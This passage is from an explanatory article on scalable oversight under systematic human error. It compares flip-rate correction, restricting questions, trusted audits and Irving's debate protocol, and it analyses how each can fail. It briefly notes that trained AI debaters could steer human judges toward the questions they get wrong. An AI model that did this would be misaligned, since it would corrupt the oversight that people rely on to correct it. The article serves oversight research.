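With flip rates μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.1, the formula turns a recorded share of 40% into (0.4 − 0.1)/0.3 = 1, or 100%. So it can correct a false majority caused by lopsided errors, provided the flip rates are right and add up to less than 1. The paper's proof that the estimated flip rates are right assumes that the recovered preferences already converge to the true ones, so it does not independently show that the method finds either.

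### What each remedy assumes

One way to lower ε is to ask only questions that people answer reliably. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. They expect less systematic bias on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, so they limit the assistant to these and exclude value judgements. They also require a setting in which a few mistakes cannot do great damage.

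How much this helps depends on the screening. Suppose ε is 10% and a screen removes 80% of the misconceptions along with 20% of the other questions. The error rate among the remaining questions falls to 2.7%, and 26% of all questions go unanswered. The screen has to use information other than the answers themselves, such as experience of where experts have turned out to be wrong.

Trusted audits supply the missing information directly, by checking the truth of randomly chosen cases with a reliable but expensive method. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm uses audits to learn in which contexts each evaluator is trustworthy, then weights the evaluators accordingly. In their experiments it recovered the true rewards when 80% of evaluators were adversarial, while taking the median did worse than a method with no protection.

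The guarantee assumes that each evaluator's reliability follows a pattern simple enough to learn and that audits reveal this pattern better than chance would. Rare errors also take a long time to find. If 1% of contexts are disputed and the learner audits 1% of rounds, an audit reaches a disputed context once in 10,000 rounds on average.

Errors that are consistent within a topic do the most harm in training, but they take the fewest audits to correct. If people are consistently right or wrong within each of 50 known topics, one audit per topic shows where to reverse the majority answer. If the misconceptions follow no pattern, each one needs its own audit. In either case, an auditor who shares the misconception will confirm it.

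Debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people may answer more reliably. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a person judges only the small question that settles the dispute. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asks what happens if people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of these small questions and nobody knows which ones.

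In Irving's proposal, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may pick any set of questions with total share at most ε and rewrite the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, Alice wins only if some argument for the claim survives every such set of errors. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on the number of errors but does not require knowing where they are.

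The drawback is that Alice may be unable to prove many true claims. Suppose an argument rests on 20 specific questions out of a million equally likely ones. They make up 0.002% of the total, so with ε = 1% Bob can rewrite all 20. A commenter on the post raised this objection for the case where Bob chooses the set after seeing the claim. An argument works only if it can draw on so many different questions that rewriting any 1% of them would not defeat it.

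The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer them towards that 1%. Developers can record the questions that arise in debates, but they still have to assume that people answer those well. A reply under the post suggests giving a sample to expert teams with more time, which helps only if the experts do not make the same errors. Another option there is to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but this does not measure how often people are wrong.

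Experiments so far give debate limited support. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that this gain has not carried over to settings where both had much the same information. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. It finds that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.
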